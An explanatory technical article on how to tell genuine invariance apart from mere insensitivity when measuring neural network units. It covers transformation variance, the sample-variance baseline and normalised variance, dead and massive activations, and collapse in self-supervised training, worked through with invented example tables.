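# Telling invariance apart from insensitivity when measuring what a neural network unit has learned

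## What does it mean for a unit to be invariant, and how is it measured?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a list of scores for "dog", "cat" and other labels, by computing many intermediate numbers. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers often pick one of these numbers and measure how much it changes when they alter the photograph in a way that shouldn't matter, such as rotating, shifting or shrinking it. If the number hardly changes, they call it invariant to that alteration. Invariance is useful because a dog is still a dog when the camera tilts. The measurement is easy to make but also easy to misread, because a number that stays the same for every photograph passes the same test.

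### Units and activations

Here, a unit is one scalar value that the network computes on the way from input to output, and its activation is the value it takes for a given input. (This differs from an "activation function" such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.) In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, a layer slides small filters across the image and records each filter's response at every position. The responses from one filter form a grid called a feature map, and each cell of the grid is a unit.

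Even a small network can have tens of thousands of units. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, count H × W × C units in a convolutional layer with C feature maps of height H and width W, the same number again in the ReLU step after it, and D more in a final layer with D outputs. With 16 feature maps of 28 by 28 cells and ten outputs, the total is 25,098 units.

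Each unit gets its input from the layer below it, but Quiroga and colleagues write every unit as a function a(x), where x is always the input to the whole network. They note that testing a layer against changes in its own direct inputs is usually easier and can often be done on paper. But that test would describe the layer in isolation. A layer that reacts strongly to changes in its direct inputs will hardly react to a rotated photograph if the layers below it have already removed the effect of rotation. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees also has a clear meaning, while rotation has no agreed equivalent for a list of 128 numbers leaving a middle layer. Treating each unit as a function of the photograph avoids this problem, and the same test can be used for units in every layer.

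### Invariance and equivariance

Take a finite list of transformations t₁, t₂, …, tₘ, for instance rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. This list is the transformation set, and it usually includes the identity, the "transformation" that changes nothing. A unit a is invariant to the set when, for every input x,

$$a(t_1(x)) = a(t_2(x)) = \dots = a(t_m(x)).$$

The same definition applies to a network's final output. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and cats, which should return the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. Mirroring changes most of the pixels but not which animal is in the picture.

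Equivariance is a looser property than invariance because the output may change, as long as it changes predictably. A function f is equivariant to a transformation t if there is a transformation t′ of the output such that f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)) for every x. Kvinge and colleagues give the example of an object detector that draws boxes around cars. If the street scene is rotated, the boxes should rotate with it. The output transformation need not resemble the input one, so a function whose feature map shifts sideways with each rotation of the image is also equivariant. If t′ leaves the output unchanged, f is invariant, which is why Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and most later authors treat invariance as a special case of equivariance.

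Inside a network, equivariance often belongs to several units together. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, describe groups of feature maps in which each map responds to the same pattern at a different orientation. When the image is rotated by 90 degrees, the response moves from one map to another. No single unit in the group is invariant, but together the units encode both the pattern and its orientation. In small convolutional networks they trained on handwritten digits, the early and middle layers showed much more rotation equivariance of this sort than rotation invariance. A unit that fails the invariance test may therefore still be part of an equivariant group.

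Equivariance is the richer property, but it is much harder to measure in a hidden layer because nobody has specified t′. Lenc and Vedaldi assumed a simple form for t′ and fitted its parameters by optimisation. A wrong assumption can make the measurement badly misleading, as Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) show in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* with a Sobel filter, which detects brightness changes along one direction. Rotating an image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's response and also flips its sign. That change is perfectly predictable, but a test that expects the response only to rotate would give a large error. They ran the filter on all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels and scored how far the original and rotated responses determine each other, without assuming any t′. The score was 1, the maximum, at 180 degrees and about 0.2 at 90 degrees, where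 the filter isn't equivariant.

Invariance needs none of this machinery. The output transformation is the identity by definition, so it is enough to compare the numbers directly.

### Selectivity

A unit that is any use for recognition must do something besides hold still. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, the 2009 paper that first proposed a measure of invariance for hidden units, ask for two things: a feature should respond strongly when the thing it represents is in the image and weakly when it is absent, and it should go on doing so under irrelevant changes. Selectivity is the name for the first of these, the degree to which a unit responds differently to different samples. (A sample is one input from the dataset, before anyone has transformed it.)

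Goodfellow and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects faces. It should keep responding as a face turns, and it should not respond when there is no face. A unit that meets only the second condition might respond to a person in one pose and miss the same person with a tilted head. A unit that responds to faces in every pose but also to wallpaper is not detecting faces either. Goodfellow and colleagues cite neurons in the human medial temporal lobe as a biological example of both properties together. These neurons respond to pictures of the actress Halle Berry from different angles and at different sizes, and even to her written name. They caution that nobody knows everything such a neuron responds to, and that a larger set of pictures might reveal other things.

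The two demands are in tension because a unit has to react to some differences between images while ignoring others that may change far more pixels. The formal definition of invariance requires only that the unit ignore certain differences, so the equalities above can hold even if a(x) is the same for a face and a wall.

### The response table

Exact equality almost never holds in a trained network, so in practice we measure how far a unit departs from it. Quiroga and colleagues base this measurement on one table per unit, which they call the ST matrix (for samples and transformations) and we call the response table.

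The unit's activations form a matrix with one row for each of n samples x₁, …, xₙ and one column for each of m transformations t₁, …, tₘ. The entry in row i and column j is a(tⱼ(xᵢ)), the unit's activation when the network's input is sample xᵢ transformed by tⱼ. For example, row 1, column 2 holds the activation for the first sample under the second transformation.

Here is a table with invented numbers for a unit that might be a face detector, with n = 3 and m = 4:

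| Sample | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First portrait | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second portrait | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Empty street | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each run of the network fills one cell in every unit's table, so the number of runs is n × m however many units there are. With 1,000 samples and 25 rotations, the small network of 25,098 units would produce more than 600 million activations. Quiroga and colleagues avoid storing them by updating a running mean and variance as each activation arrives.

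### Transformation variance

The variance of a list of numbers measures how widely they spread around their mean. Subtract the mean from each number, square the differences, add up the squares, and divide by one less than the count of numbers. For a list v₁, …, vₘ with mean v̄,

$$\mathrm{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_m) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j - \bar{v})^2.$$

It is zero when all the numbers are equal and positive otherwise.

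Transformation variance, or TV, is the variance of each row of the response table, averaged over the rows:

$$\mathrm{TV}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}\big(a(t_1(x_i)), \dots, a(t_m(x_i))\big).$$

In the example, the first portrait's activations have a mean of 5 and differ from that mean by 0, −1, 0 and 1. The squared differences add up to 2, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of about 0.67. The variance is about 2.67 for the second portrait and 0 for the empty street, so TV, the mean of the three variances, is about 1.11.

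Working along the rows compares each sample only with transformed versions of itself. Taking the variance of all twelve numbers at once would mix the variation from transforming a sample with the variation from swapping one sample for another. *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues), considers this pooled variance and rejects it for that reason. In the invented table, the pooled variance is 6, more than five times the TV. Most of it comes from the gap between the portraits and the street, which a face detector ought to have.

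If TV is 0, every row is constant, and the unit is exactly invariant on the samples and transformations in the table. (The definition requires equality for every possible input, which no finite table can check.) A value above 0 is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of the unit's activations. Multiplying them all by ten raises TV a hundredfold without changing the unit's behaviour under rotation in any relevant sense. Scales differ a lot in practice. In the convolutional networks that Quiroga and colleagues trained, activations were much smaller in the convolutional layers than in the later, fully connected layers, which made TV lower in the convolutional layers. A TV of 1.11 therefore means little without something to compare it with, such as the unit's variation between samples.

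Quiroga and colleagues average the TV of a feature map's units over all positions in the grid. Otherwise, each unit at the border of the image would count as a separate finding, even though these units usually carry little information about the object.

### Measuring accuracy instead

Much research on invariance examines only a network's outputs. Researchers transform the test images, count how many the network still classifies correctly, and plot accuracy against the angle of rotation or the position of the object. This method needs only the network's answers, and the result is directly relevant to whether the network will work, but it doesn't show how or where in the network a stable answer arises.

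Kvinge and colleagues prove a proposition that explains why. When a network is divided into an early part and a late part, the whole network is invariant if the early part is exactly invariant, but it can also be invariant when neither part is. For example, one hidden unit might respond only to upright digits and another only to upside-down digits, with equal strength. If the next layer adds their responses, the sum is the same for both orientations, and accuracy on rotated digits can be perfect even though neither hidden unit is invariant.

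*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) reports something like this in trained networks. The researchers trained two small networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9 because it becomes a 6 when inverted. One was an ordinary network that could learn invariance only from rotated training images, and the other had weight constraints that guaranteed it. Their accuracies were similar, at 94.0% for the ordinary network and 94.6% for the constrained one. But when the researchers compared the raw class scores for an image and its rotated copies, the error was 98.6 for the ordinary network and 0 for the constrained one. Like TV, this error depends on how large the scores are, so they also used a comparison that does not. They mapped which pixels most influenced each answer, turned the maps back to a common orientation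 and computed their similarity, which was 0.17 for the ordinary network and 1.00 for the constrained one. The ordinary network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation. The researchers also found that this kind of invariance degrades quickly when the inputs stop resembling the training data, which matters for use outside the laboratory.

Kvinge and colleagues got a similar result with larger convolutional networks, ten ordinary ones and ten with rotation built in. All exceeded 98% accuracy on rotated digits. The layers of the networks with rotation built in were much closer to equivariant, while the ordinary networks seemed to become invariant only in the final layers, by some other means.

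An accuracy curve also can't show whether a layer has lost the information about an object's position and orientation or kept it in a rearranged form, because both can produce the same drop in accuracy. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) draw this distinction in *SEIS*. Later layers can still use the rearranged information. Even when accuracy holds up, it doesn't show which features are invariant or to what, as Goodfellow and colleagues complained in 2009.

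We can answer these questions for each layer and unit by measuring activations, the numbers inside the network, but invariance inside a network has no fixed relation to how well the network performs. Bruintjes and colleagues compared six image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended somewhat to have more translation equivariance in their early and middle layers. They found little relation between accuracy and rotation equivariance in those layers. Six models is a small sample, so I would not read much into either result.

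## Why does low variance across transformations not show that a unit has learned something?

Suppose a unit outputs 7 for every image. Its output stays at 7 when the image rotates, so it meets the definition of rotation invariance exactly and its transformation variance is 0. Its variance would also be 0 for any other set of transformations, including one that scrambles the pixels or swaps a portrait for an empty street, because its output carries no information about the image.

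A low TV therefore has at least three possible explanations. The unit may distinguish between samples and tolerate the transformation, which is what researchers usually hope to find. It may be insensitive, with nearly the same value for every sample, transformed or not. Or its values may be small, so that even a large proportional change produces a small variance.

### Four units

The table below gives invented activations for four units. Each cell is one row of a unit's response table and lists that unit's activations for one sample under three transformations.

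| Unit | First sample | Second sample | Third sample | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 11 | 2, 1, 3 | 5, 6, 4 | 1 |
| B | 5, 4, 6 | 5, 6, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.01, 0.05, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.11 | 0.0016 |
| D | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 0 |

Unit A is the useful one because its value identifies the sample under all three transformations. It stays between 9 and 11 for the first sample, between 1 and 3 for the second and between 4 and 6 for the third, and these ranges don't overlap. Unit B takes the values 4, 5 and 6 for every sample, only in a different order, so its value gives no information about which sample the network received. Yet every row of both units has a variance of exactly 1, and the two units have the same TV.

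Unit C's TV makes it look far more invariant than A or B, but C responds mainly to the transformation. Its value for the first sample grows ninefold under transformation, while swapping one sample for the next changes it by only 0.01. Unit D never changes. Ranking the units by TV puts D first and C second, with A and B tied for last.

TV can't separate A from B because it depends only on differences within a row, so adding the same number to every value in a row doesn't change it. For example, subtracting 5 from each value in A's first row and adding 3 to each value in its second gives 5, 4, 6 / 5, 4, 6 / 5, 6, 4. The TV is still 1, but the three samples now produce the same three values, as they do in B. A is useful because its values vary down the columns, which TV doesn't measure.

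C's TV is low because its values are on a small scale. Multiplying them all by 25 would raise its TV from 0.0016 to 1, level with A and B. In a ReLU network, an engineer can do this without changing any of the network's outputs. Because ReLU(25z) equals 25 × ReLU(z), multiplying the weights and bias leading into the unit by 25 multiplies its values by 25, and dividing the weights leading out of it by 25 cancels the effect on the rest of the network. A small TV may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of scale.

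Correcting for scale alone doesn't solve the problem of D. Cooper, Harari and colleagues, in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, studied networks that had to recognise individual aeroplanes, cars and block figures from unfamiliar angles. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, and each object, they compared the average activation p over one set of orientations with the average q over another:

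$$\text{score} = 1 - \left|\frac{q - p}{q + p}\right|.$$

The score is 1 when the two averages are equal and 0 when the neuron responds to only one of the two sets. Multiplying both p and q by 25 doesn't change it. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.09, two of the values of unit C, the score is only 0.2, so it now reflects the ninefold change even though both values are small. But unit D still scores 1. Cooper and colleagues noticed this problem in neurons that barely respond to anything, which can get what they call a "high, yet trivial, invariance". They excluded neurons that never responded to any image and counted only responses above a threshold.

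### Dead units

Units with a constant value are common in some trained networks. The best-known kind is the dead ReLU unit, whose output is always zero because the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias, is negative for every training sample.

*How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) explains why the unit then tends to stay dead. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the network's error. When the weighted sum is negative, a small change in a weight leaves the output at zero, so the error doesn't change. The unit's weights therefore get no learning signal, and none passes through the unit to the layer below. The lower layer can still learn through other units, and a change there may revive the dead one. A dead unit's response table contains only zeros, so its TV is 0.

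In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted dead units in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The units they counted, called neurons, are in the feed-forward block of each layer, and each neuron computes a value at every token (a word or piece of a word). They ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, legal documents, computer code, Reddit posts and other text through the models. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. Smaller models had fewer dead neurons. The layers with many dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and the second half was fully active.

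In a layer like that, TV would be nearly useless for ranking neurons, because the dead ones would fill the top 70% of the list. Averaging over only the most invariant units, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with their own measure, would make things worse by selecting the dead neurons. Since dead neurons are concentrated early in the network, averaging TV by layer could also make the early layers look unusually invariant.

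These neurons may not all be dead in the strict sense. As Voita and colleagues point out, a neuron that never activates may be unable to, or it may respond to a pattern so rare that it didn't occur in 20 million tokens. The second possibility is plausible because many active neurons in the same layers respond to only a handful of tokens. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that detect specific tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them responds to "weather" with and without a capital letter, and it would look dead in a collection of texts that never used the word.

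Inactivity on a small amount of data is even weaker evidence. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on one example stayed inactive on every example in the test set. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that units for rare meanings often look dead in a single batch of text. The paper therefore counted a unit as dead only if its largest absolute value stayed at or below a small threshold for 10,000 training steps, which covered between ten and fifty million tokens. It also tracked how many of the dead units became active again in the next 10,000 steps. A unit can therefore be called insensitive only with respect to a particular set of samples.

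Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose activation varies with a token's position in the text but hardly at all with the words. Replacing a word with another of the same length in tokens would leave such a neuron's activation unchanged, whether the new word is a synonym or unrelated. A test that used only synonyms would therefore make the neuron appear invariant to changes of wording that preserve the meaning.

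### Dead units in newer models

Many newer models replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, which seldom output exactly zero. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) therefore counted a neuron as dead if its output was exactly zero across the whole dataset in a ReLU model, or stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 in other models. They examined the first, middle and last layers of several models on five datasets. In the first layer, 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, and 22% in Phi-2, which uses GELU, but at most 0.05% were dead in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen models, which all use SiLU. In the middle and last layers, no model exceeded 0.25% at full precision. Storing the weights less precisely made almost no difference to the number of dead neurons.

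A fixed band of ±0.1 doesn't distinguish between two of the explanations for low TV. Unit C reaches 0.11, just enough not to be labelled "dead". If all its values were halved, it would count as dead, even though its relative responses to different inputs would be the same. Some of the dead neurons in Phi-2 may therefore be units with small values rather than units that don't respond to the input. The OPT figure doesn't have this problem, since exact zeros don't depend on scale.

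Training, as well as the activation function, affects how often units stay at zero. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with an L1 penalty, which adds to the training loss for every nonzero activation so that the models need less computation to run. With the penalty that the paper recommends, more than 30% of the feed-forward neurons stayed at zero for an entire training step of about a million tokens, and larger penalties silenced more. A million tokens is a short test for neurons that respond to rare patterns, as argued above, so some of these neurons probably activate on other text.

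Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, traced another cause to Muon, a popular method for updating a network's weights. The weights leading into a feed-forward block form a matrix with one row per neuron and usually more rows than columns. Muon replaces each proposed update to this matrix with a nearby one whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, but whose rows can differ in length. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) meets the condition on columns, but gives the third neuron no update. Dewulf and colleagues show that this imbalance can reinforce itself, so that some neurons keep receiving tiny updates and eventually stop contributing to the output. They found such neurons in models that other developers had trained with Muon and published, again mostly in the early layers. A version of Muon that equalises the row lengths prevented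 neuron death in all their experiments.

Their definition of death is based on learning signals and updates rather than a count of zero activations, so a neuron that stops learning could in principle still vary with the input. But many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, and a row of weights that otherwise gets almost no updates would drift towards zero. The neuron's activations would then become small for all inputs, which again produces a low TV.

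Even tools for interpreting networks contain dead units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set, in the hope that each unit will have a recognisable meaning. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) counted the units that never fired on the autoencoder's training data. For one text model, these were about 29% of the units when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time and 4% when it could use 256. For another model, they were between 1% and 5%. Adding a training term meant to revive dead units cut the average count in the worst case from 2,713 to 38, though the second figure is very uncertain because there were only three runs.

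These shares range from zero to more than 70%, depending on the model, the layer, the training method and the definition, so a researcher can't assume that a new network has few enough insensitive units to ignore.

### Units that are always on

A unit can also be insensitive while its value is high, as D is. Transformers, the standard design for language models, keep a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few of these numbers are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers for a short text were this large. The largest was above 2,000, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. They always appeared at the same two places in the list, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

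Across 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5% of its mean. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, or 150% of its mean. To test whether the remaining variation mattered, the researchers replaced the massive activations with their averages. Perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 5.47 on Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five sets of questions went from 68.95% to 68.94%. When they set the same activations to zero instead, perplexity became too large for the computer to represent and accuracy fell to 36.75%. The model therefore needs these activations but works about as well when they don't vary with the text. They act like a bias, the constant that a layer adds to its weighted sum. The researchers also found such activations in some image models.

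Quiroga and colleagues write that a unit is of no use to the network if its output varies with neither the transformation nor the sample. This is true of a ReLU unit stuck at zero, but not of a unit that always outputs 2,557. Although an insensitive unit carries no information about the input, the network may still depend on its constant output.

How much a network depends on its massive activations differs from model to model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. Overwriting the massive activations with their averages was nearly always harmless, so their constancy seems to be general. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers found no clear way to predict which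 models this would harm.

Massive activations are nearly constant only relative to their size, and TV measures absolute variation. A standard deviation of 141 corresponds to a variance of nearly 20,000, compared with 0.09 for an activation of median size. Those figures describe variation between texts. If transforming a single text moved the large activation by a standard deviation of only 1% of its mean, its TV would be about 650. The unit would then rank among the least invariant in the model by TV, even though it is one of the steadiest relative to its size.

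The result reverses one step later in the computation. Before each block, most current language models normalise the hidden state h, a list of d numbers, by dividing it by its length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) show in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* what normalisation does to a token with massive activations. The large values keep an almost fixed ratio to one another and account for nearly all of the hidden state's length. For example, if one token's large values are 2,600 and −1,530 and another's are 2,500 and −1,470, dividing each pair by its length gives 0.862 and −0.507 for both tokens, to three decimal places. An ordinary value of 0.2 or 0.5, divided by the same length of about 3,000, becomes less than 0.0002. (Multiplying by √d rescales all of these numbers equally.) After normalisation, the large units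 are nearly constant and the ordinary ones are tiny, so both uninformative explanations for a low TV apply within a single hidden state.

The first token's massive activations have little to do with its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text, and at least 98% of each model's tokens produced massive activations there. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early layers process it the same way whatever follows. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the resulting values and their direction stayed highly consistent across tasks and texts in Qwen3-4B. That model doesn't place a special marker at the start of its input, so an identical first marker can't explain this consistency.

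At later tokens, the value at the same place in the list can switch between ordinary and massive. In LLaMA2-7B, for instance, the value depends on whether the token is the first full stop. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one number in the input to a particular feed-forward block controls the switch. If every sample begins with an ordinary first word, the value would therefore be constant at the first token, but not necessarily at later ones.

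The constants also depend on the design of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied how they normalised the hidden state. An extra normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. A model of this kind can learn language equally well without the extreme constants, so their near-invariance is poor evidence of anything the model has learned about its text.

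### When training itself favours a constant

Training a network to be invariant can also produce insensitive units. A common way to learn from photographs without labels is to show a network several transformed copies of each photograph and adjust the weights until the outputs for those copies agree. For one output unit a, the simplest objective is the squared difference between its values on two copies of the same photograph, averaged over all pairs of copies and then over photographs.

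This objective is TV multiplied by two. For any list of m values,

$$\mathrm{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_m) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j<k}(v_j - v_k)^2,$$

and the list has m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the average squared difference is twice the variance. In A's first row, 10, 9, 11, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, and the variance is 1.

Training for agreement alone therefore amounts to minimising TV, and a constant output achieves the minimum of 0. The network can produce a constant output simply by setting the last layer's weights to zero, leaving only the bias. Shrinking those weights lowers the objective steadily, since halving them always cuts it to a quarter. Researchers call this outcome collapse, where the training loss is excellent even though the network has learned nothing about the photographs.

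Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) ruled out the constant in *Slow Feature Analysis*, a method for learning invariances from a changing input such as video. They reasoned that the pixels of a scene change quickly as an object moves, while the identity of the object changes slowly. They therefore looked for functions of the input whose output y(t) changes as slowly as possible, which means minimising the time average of the squared rate of change, ⟨ẏ²⟩. A constant would win again, so they required each output to satisfy

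$$\langle y \rangle = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle y^2 \rangle = 1.$$

The output must have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 over time. This rules out a constant output, which has zero variance. An output also gains no advantage from having small values, because scaling it up to a variance of 1 makes its changes larger too. Different outputs must also be uncorrelated, so they can't all duplicate the slowest one.

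This constraint changes how the four units rank. Suppose a video presents the three samples in turn, each under its three transformations, so that A's output runs 10, 9, 11, 2, 1, 3, 5, 6, 4. The average squared step from one frame to the next approximates the squared rate of change. It is 12.5 for A, about 2.1 for B, 0.0024 for C and 0 for D, so without the constraint A is the worst of the four. Rescaling each output to variance 1 divides these numbers by the variance of that output over the whole sequence. That gives about 1.1 for A, 2.1 for C and 3.2 for B, while D is excluded because its variance is zero. A is now the slowest because most of its variation comes from changes of sample, including a jump of 9 between the first and second, and it moves little within each sample.

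VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2022 in a paper of that name, applies a similar idea to networks that learn from pairs of transformed images. The name stands for variance, invariance and covariance regularisation. The invariance term is the squared difference between the outputs for two transformed copies of an image. The variance term looks at each output unit across a batch of different images and adds a penalty if its standard deviation falls below a target, normally 1:

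$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z) + \varepsilon}\right).$$

Here z lists the unit's values for the batch, and ε is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. In the response table, the invariance term compares values across each row, and the variance term measures their spread down a column. D would receive almost the full penalty and A none.

The formula takes the square root of the variance because a penalty on the variance itself would have a gradient that shrank in proportion to the spread of the values. The push away from collapse would then be weakest when the values were closest to collapsing. The gradient of the standard deviation stays roughly the same size until the spread is so small that ε dominates. When Bardes, Ponce and LeCun removed the variance term, training collapsed. The covariance term, like the third condition in slow feature analysis, discourages the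 output units from carrying the same information.

Slow feature analysis requires its outputs to have a set variance, while VICReg only penalizes low variance, so a VICReg unit may fall somewhat below the target if other parts of the objective outweigh the penalty. VICReg also applies its variance term only to the network's final outputs. A ReLU unit in an earlier layer can still be dead, because the outputs can vary enough to satisfy the term without that unit varying.

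## How does a sample-variance baseline separate the two explanations?

TV doesn't distinguish unit A from unit B because it doesn't compare responses to different samples. Quiroga and colleagues therefore also measure the variation down the columns of the response table, where the transformation stays fixed and the sample changes. They divide TV, the variation along the rows, by this sample variation. A unit that detects something despite rotation should vary far more between samples than between rotations of one sample. An insensitive unit barely varies in either direction, so a low TV alone no longer makes it look invariant.

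### Sample variance and normalised variance

Sample variance, or SV, is the variance of each column of the response table, averaged over the columns:

$$\mathrm{SV}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{Var}\big(a(t_j(x_1)), \dots, a(t_j(x_n))\big).$$

(Textbooks use "sample variance" for the formula with divisor n − 1, which is the Var inside both TV and SV. Here the name means variance between samples.) Normalised variance, or NV, is the ratio of the two averages:

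$$\mathrm{NV}(a) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}(a)}{\mathrm{SV}(a)}.$$

Quiroga and colleagues introduced this ratio in 2019 under the name V, and the 2023 paper calls it normalised variance. The papers are a safer basis for code than *Measuring transformation (in)variances in Neural Networks*, a set of slides by Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues. The slides show the same table with samples as rows but take the transformation variance down the columns, which would invert the ratio.

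The first column of unit A's table holds its activations for the three samples under the first transformation: 10, 2 and 5. Their variance is 16.33. The second column (9, 1, 6) also has a variance of 16.33 and the third (11, 3, 4) has a variance of 19, so SV is 17.22. The same calculation for all four units gives:

| Unit | TV | SV | NV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 17.22 | 0.058 |
| B | 1 | 0.889 | 1.125 |
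| C | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| D | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A and B had the same TV but have very different NVs. Transforming a sample produces about 6% as much variance in A as replacing it with another sample. In B, the two changes produce about the same variance, as we'd expect of a unit whose value gives no information about the sample. C had a tiny TV, but its SV is sixteen times smaller, so the ratio shows that C responds mainly to the transformation. D has no NV because 0/0 is undefined, which is appropriate for a unit that provides no evidence either way.

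The hypothetical face detector from the first section had a TV of 1.11, which is hard to interpret on its own. Dividing this by the detector's SV of 7.83 gives an NV of 0.14.

### Why not pool all the cells?

In 2019, Quiroga and colleagues rejected a single variance over the whole table because it mixes the effects of samples and transformations. For the four units, this pooled variance is 13 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.0013 for C and 0 for D. If a low value meant invariance, A would rank as by far the least invariant because its response varies across samples, which is what makes it useful.

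The pooled variance wouldn't make a good baseline either. Dividing TV by it gives 0.08 for A, 1.33 for B and 1.25 for C. This separates A from the other two, but it makes C look slightly more invariant than B, although C changes ninefold under transformation. The pooled variance includes the effect of the transformation, so a unit that reacts strongly to transformation raises its own baseline. In a table of three rows and three columns, the ratio cannot exceed 1.33. SV avoids most of this problem because each column holds the transformation fixed.

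### What the ratio compares

A unit's activation can depend on the sample, on the transformation, or on the particular combination of the two. To separate these, write the cell in row i and column j as a sum of four parts:

$$a(t_j(x_i)) = \mu + s_i + \tau_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here μ is the mean of the whole table. The sample effect sᵢ is the mean of row i minus μ, and the transformation effect τⱼ is the mean of column j minus μ. The interaction eᵢⱼ is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting μ, sᵢ and τⱼ. In A's table, μ is 5.67 and the first row has a mean of 10, so s₁ is 4.33. The second column has a mean of 5.33, so τ₂ is −0.33. The sum of μ, s₁ and τ₂ is 9.67, but the cell in row 1, column 2 holds 9, so e₁₂ is −0.67.

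Statisticians use this kind of decomposition in the analysis of variance, a family of methods for comparing groups of measurements. Quiroga and colleagues point out that the response table resembles the table of observations in such an analysis, with the transformations as treatments.

By construction, the sample effects add up to zero, the transformation effects add up to zero, and the interactions add up to zero along every row and down every column. Along row i, μ and sᵢ don't change, so they contribute nothing to the variance of the row, which is

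$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\tau_j + e_{ij})^2.$$

Expanding the square gives τⱼ², eᵢⱼ² and the cross term 2τⱼeᵢⱼ. When we average over the rows, the cross terms cancel because the interactions in each column add up to zero. The same argument works for the columns, where μ and τⱼ stay fixed. If E is the sum of all the squared interactions, then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \mathrm{Var}(\tau) + \frac{E}{n(m-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{SV} = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{E}{m(n-1)}.$$

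The two interaction terms are equal when the table has as many samples as transformations, and nearly equal when it has many of both. Calling their common value I, we get

$$\mathrm{NV} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + I}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + I}, \qquad 1 - \mathrm{NV} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s) - \mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + I}.$$

NV is therefore below 1 when the sample effect has a larger variance than the transformation effect, and above 1 when its variance is smaller. The interaction appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it doesn't affect whether the ratio is above or below 1, but a large interaction brings the ratio closer to 1.

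The tables of the four units are square, so these formulas hold exactly for them:

| Unit | Sample effect | Transformation effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.33 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| B | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same transformation effect and interaction, and differ only in the sample effect, which TV leaves out. C has no interaction because each transformation adds the same amount to its value for every sample. Most of its variation comes from the transformation rather than the sample.

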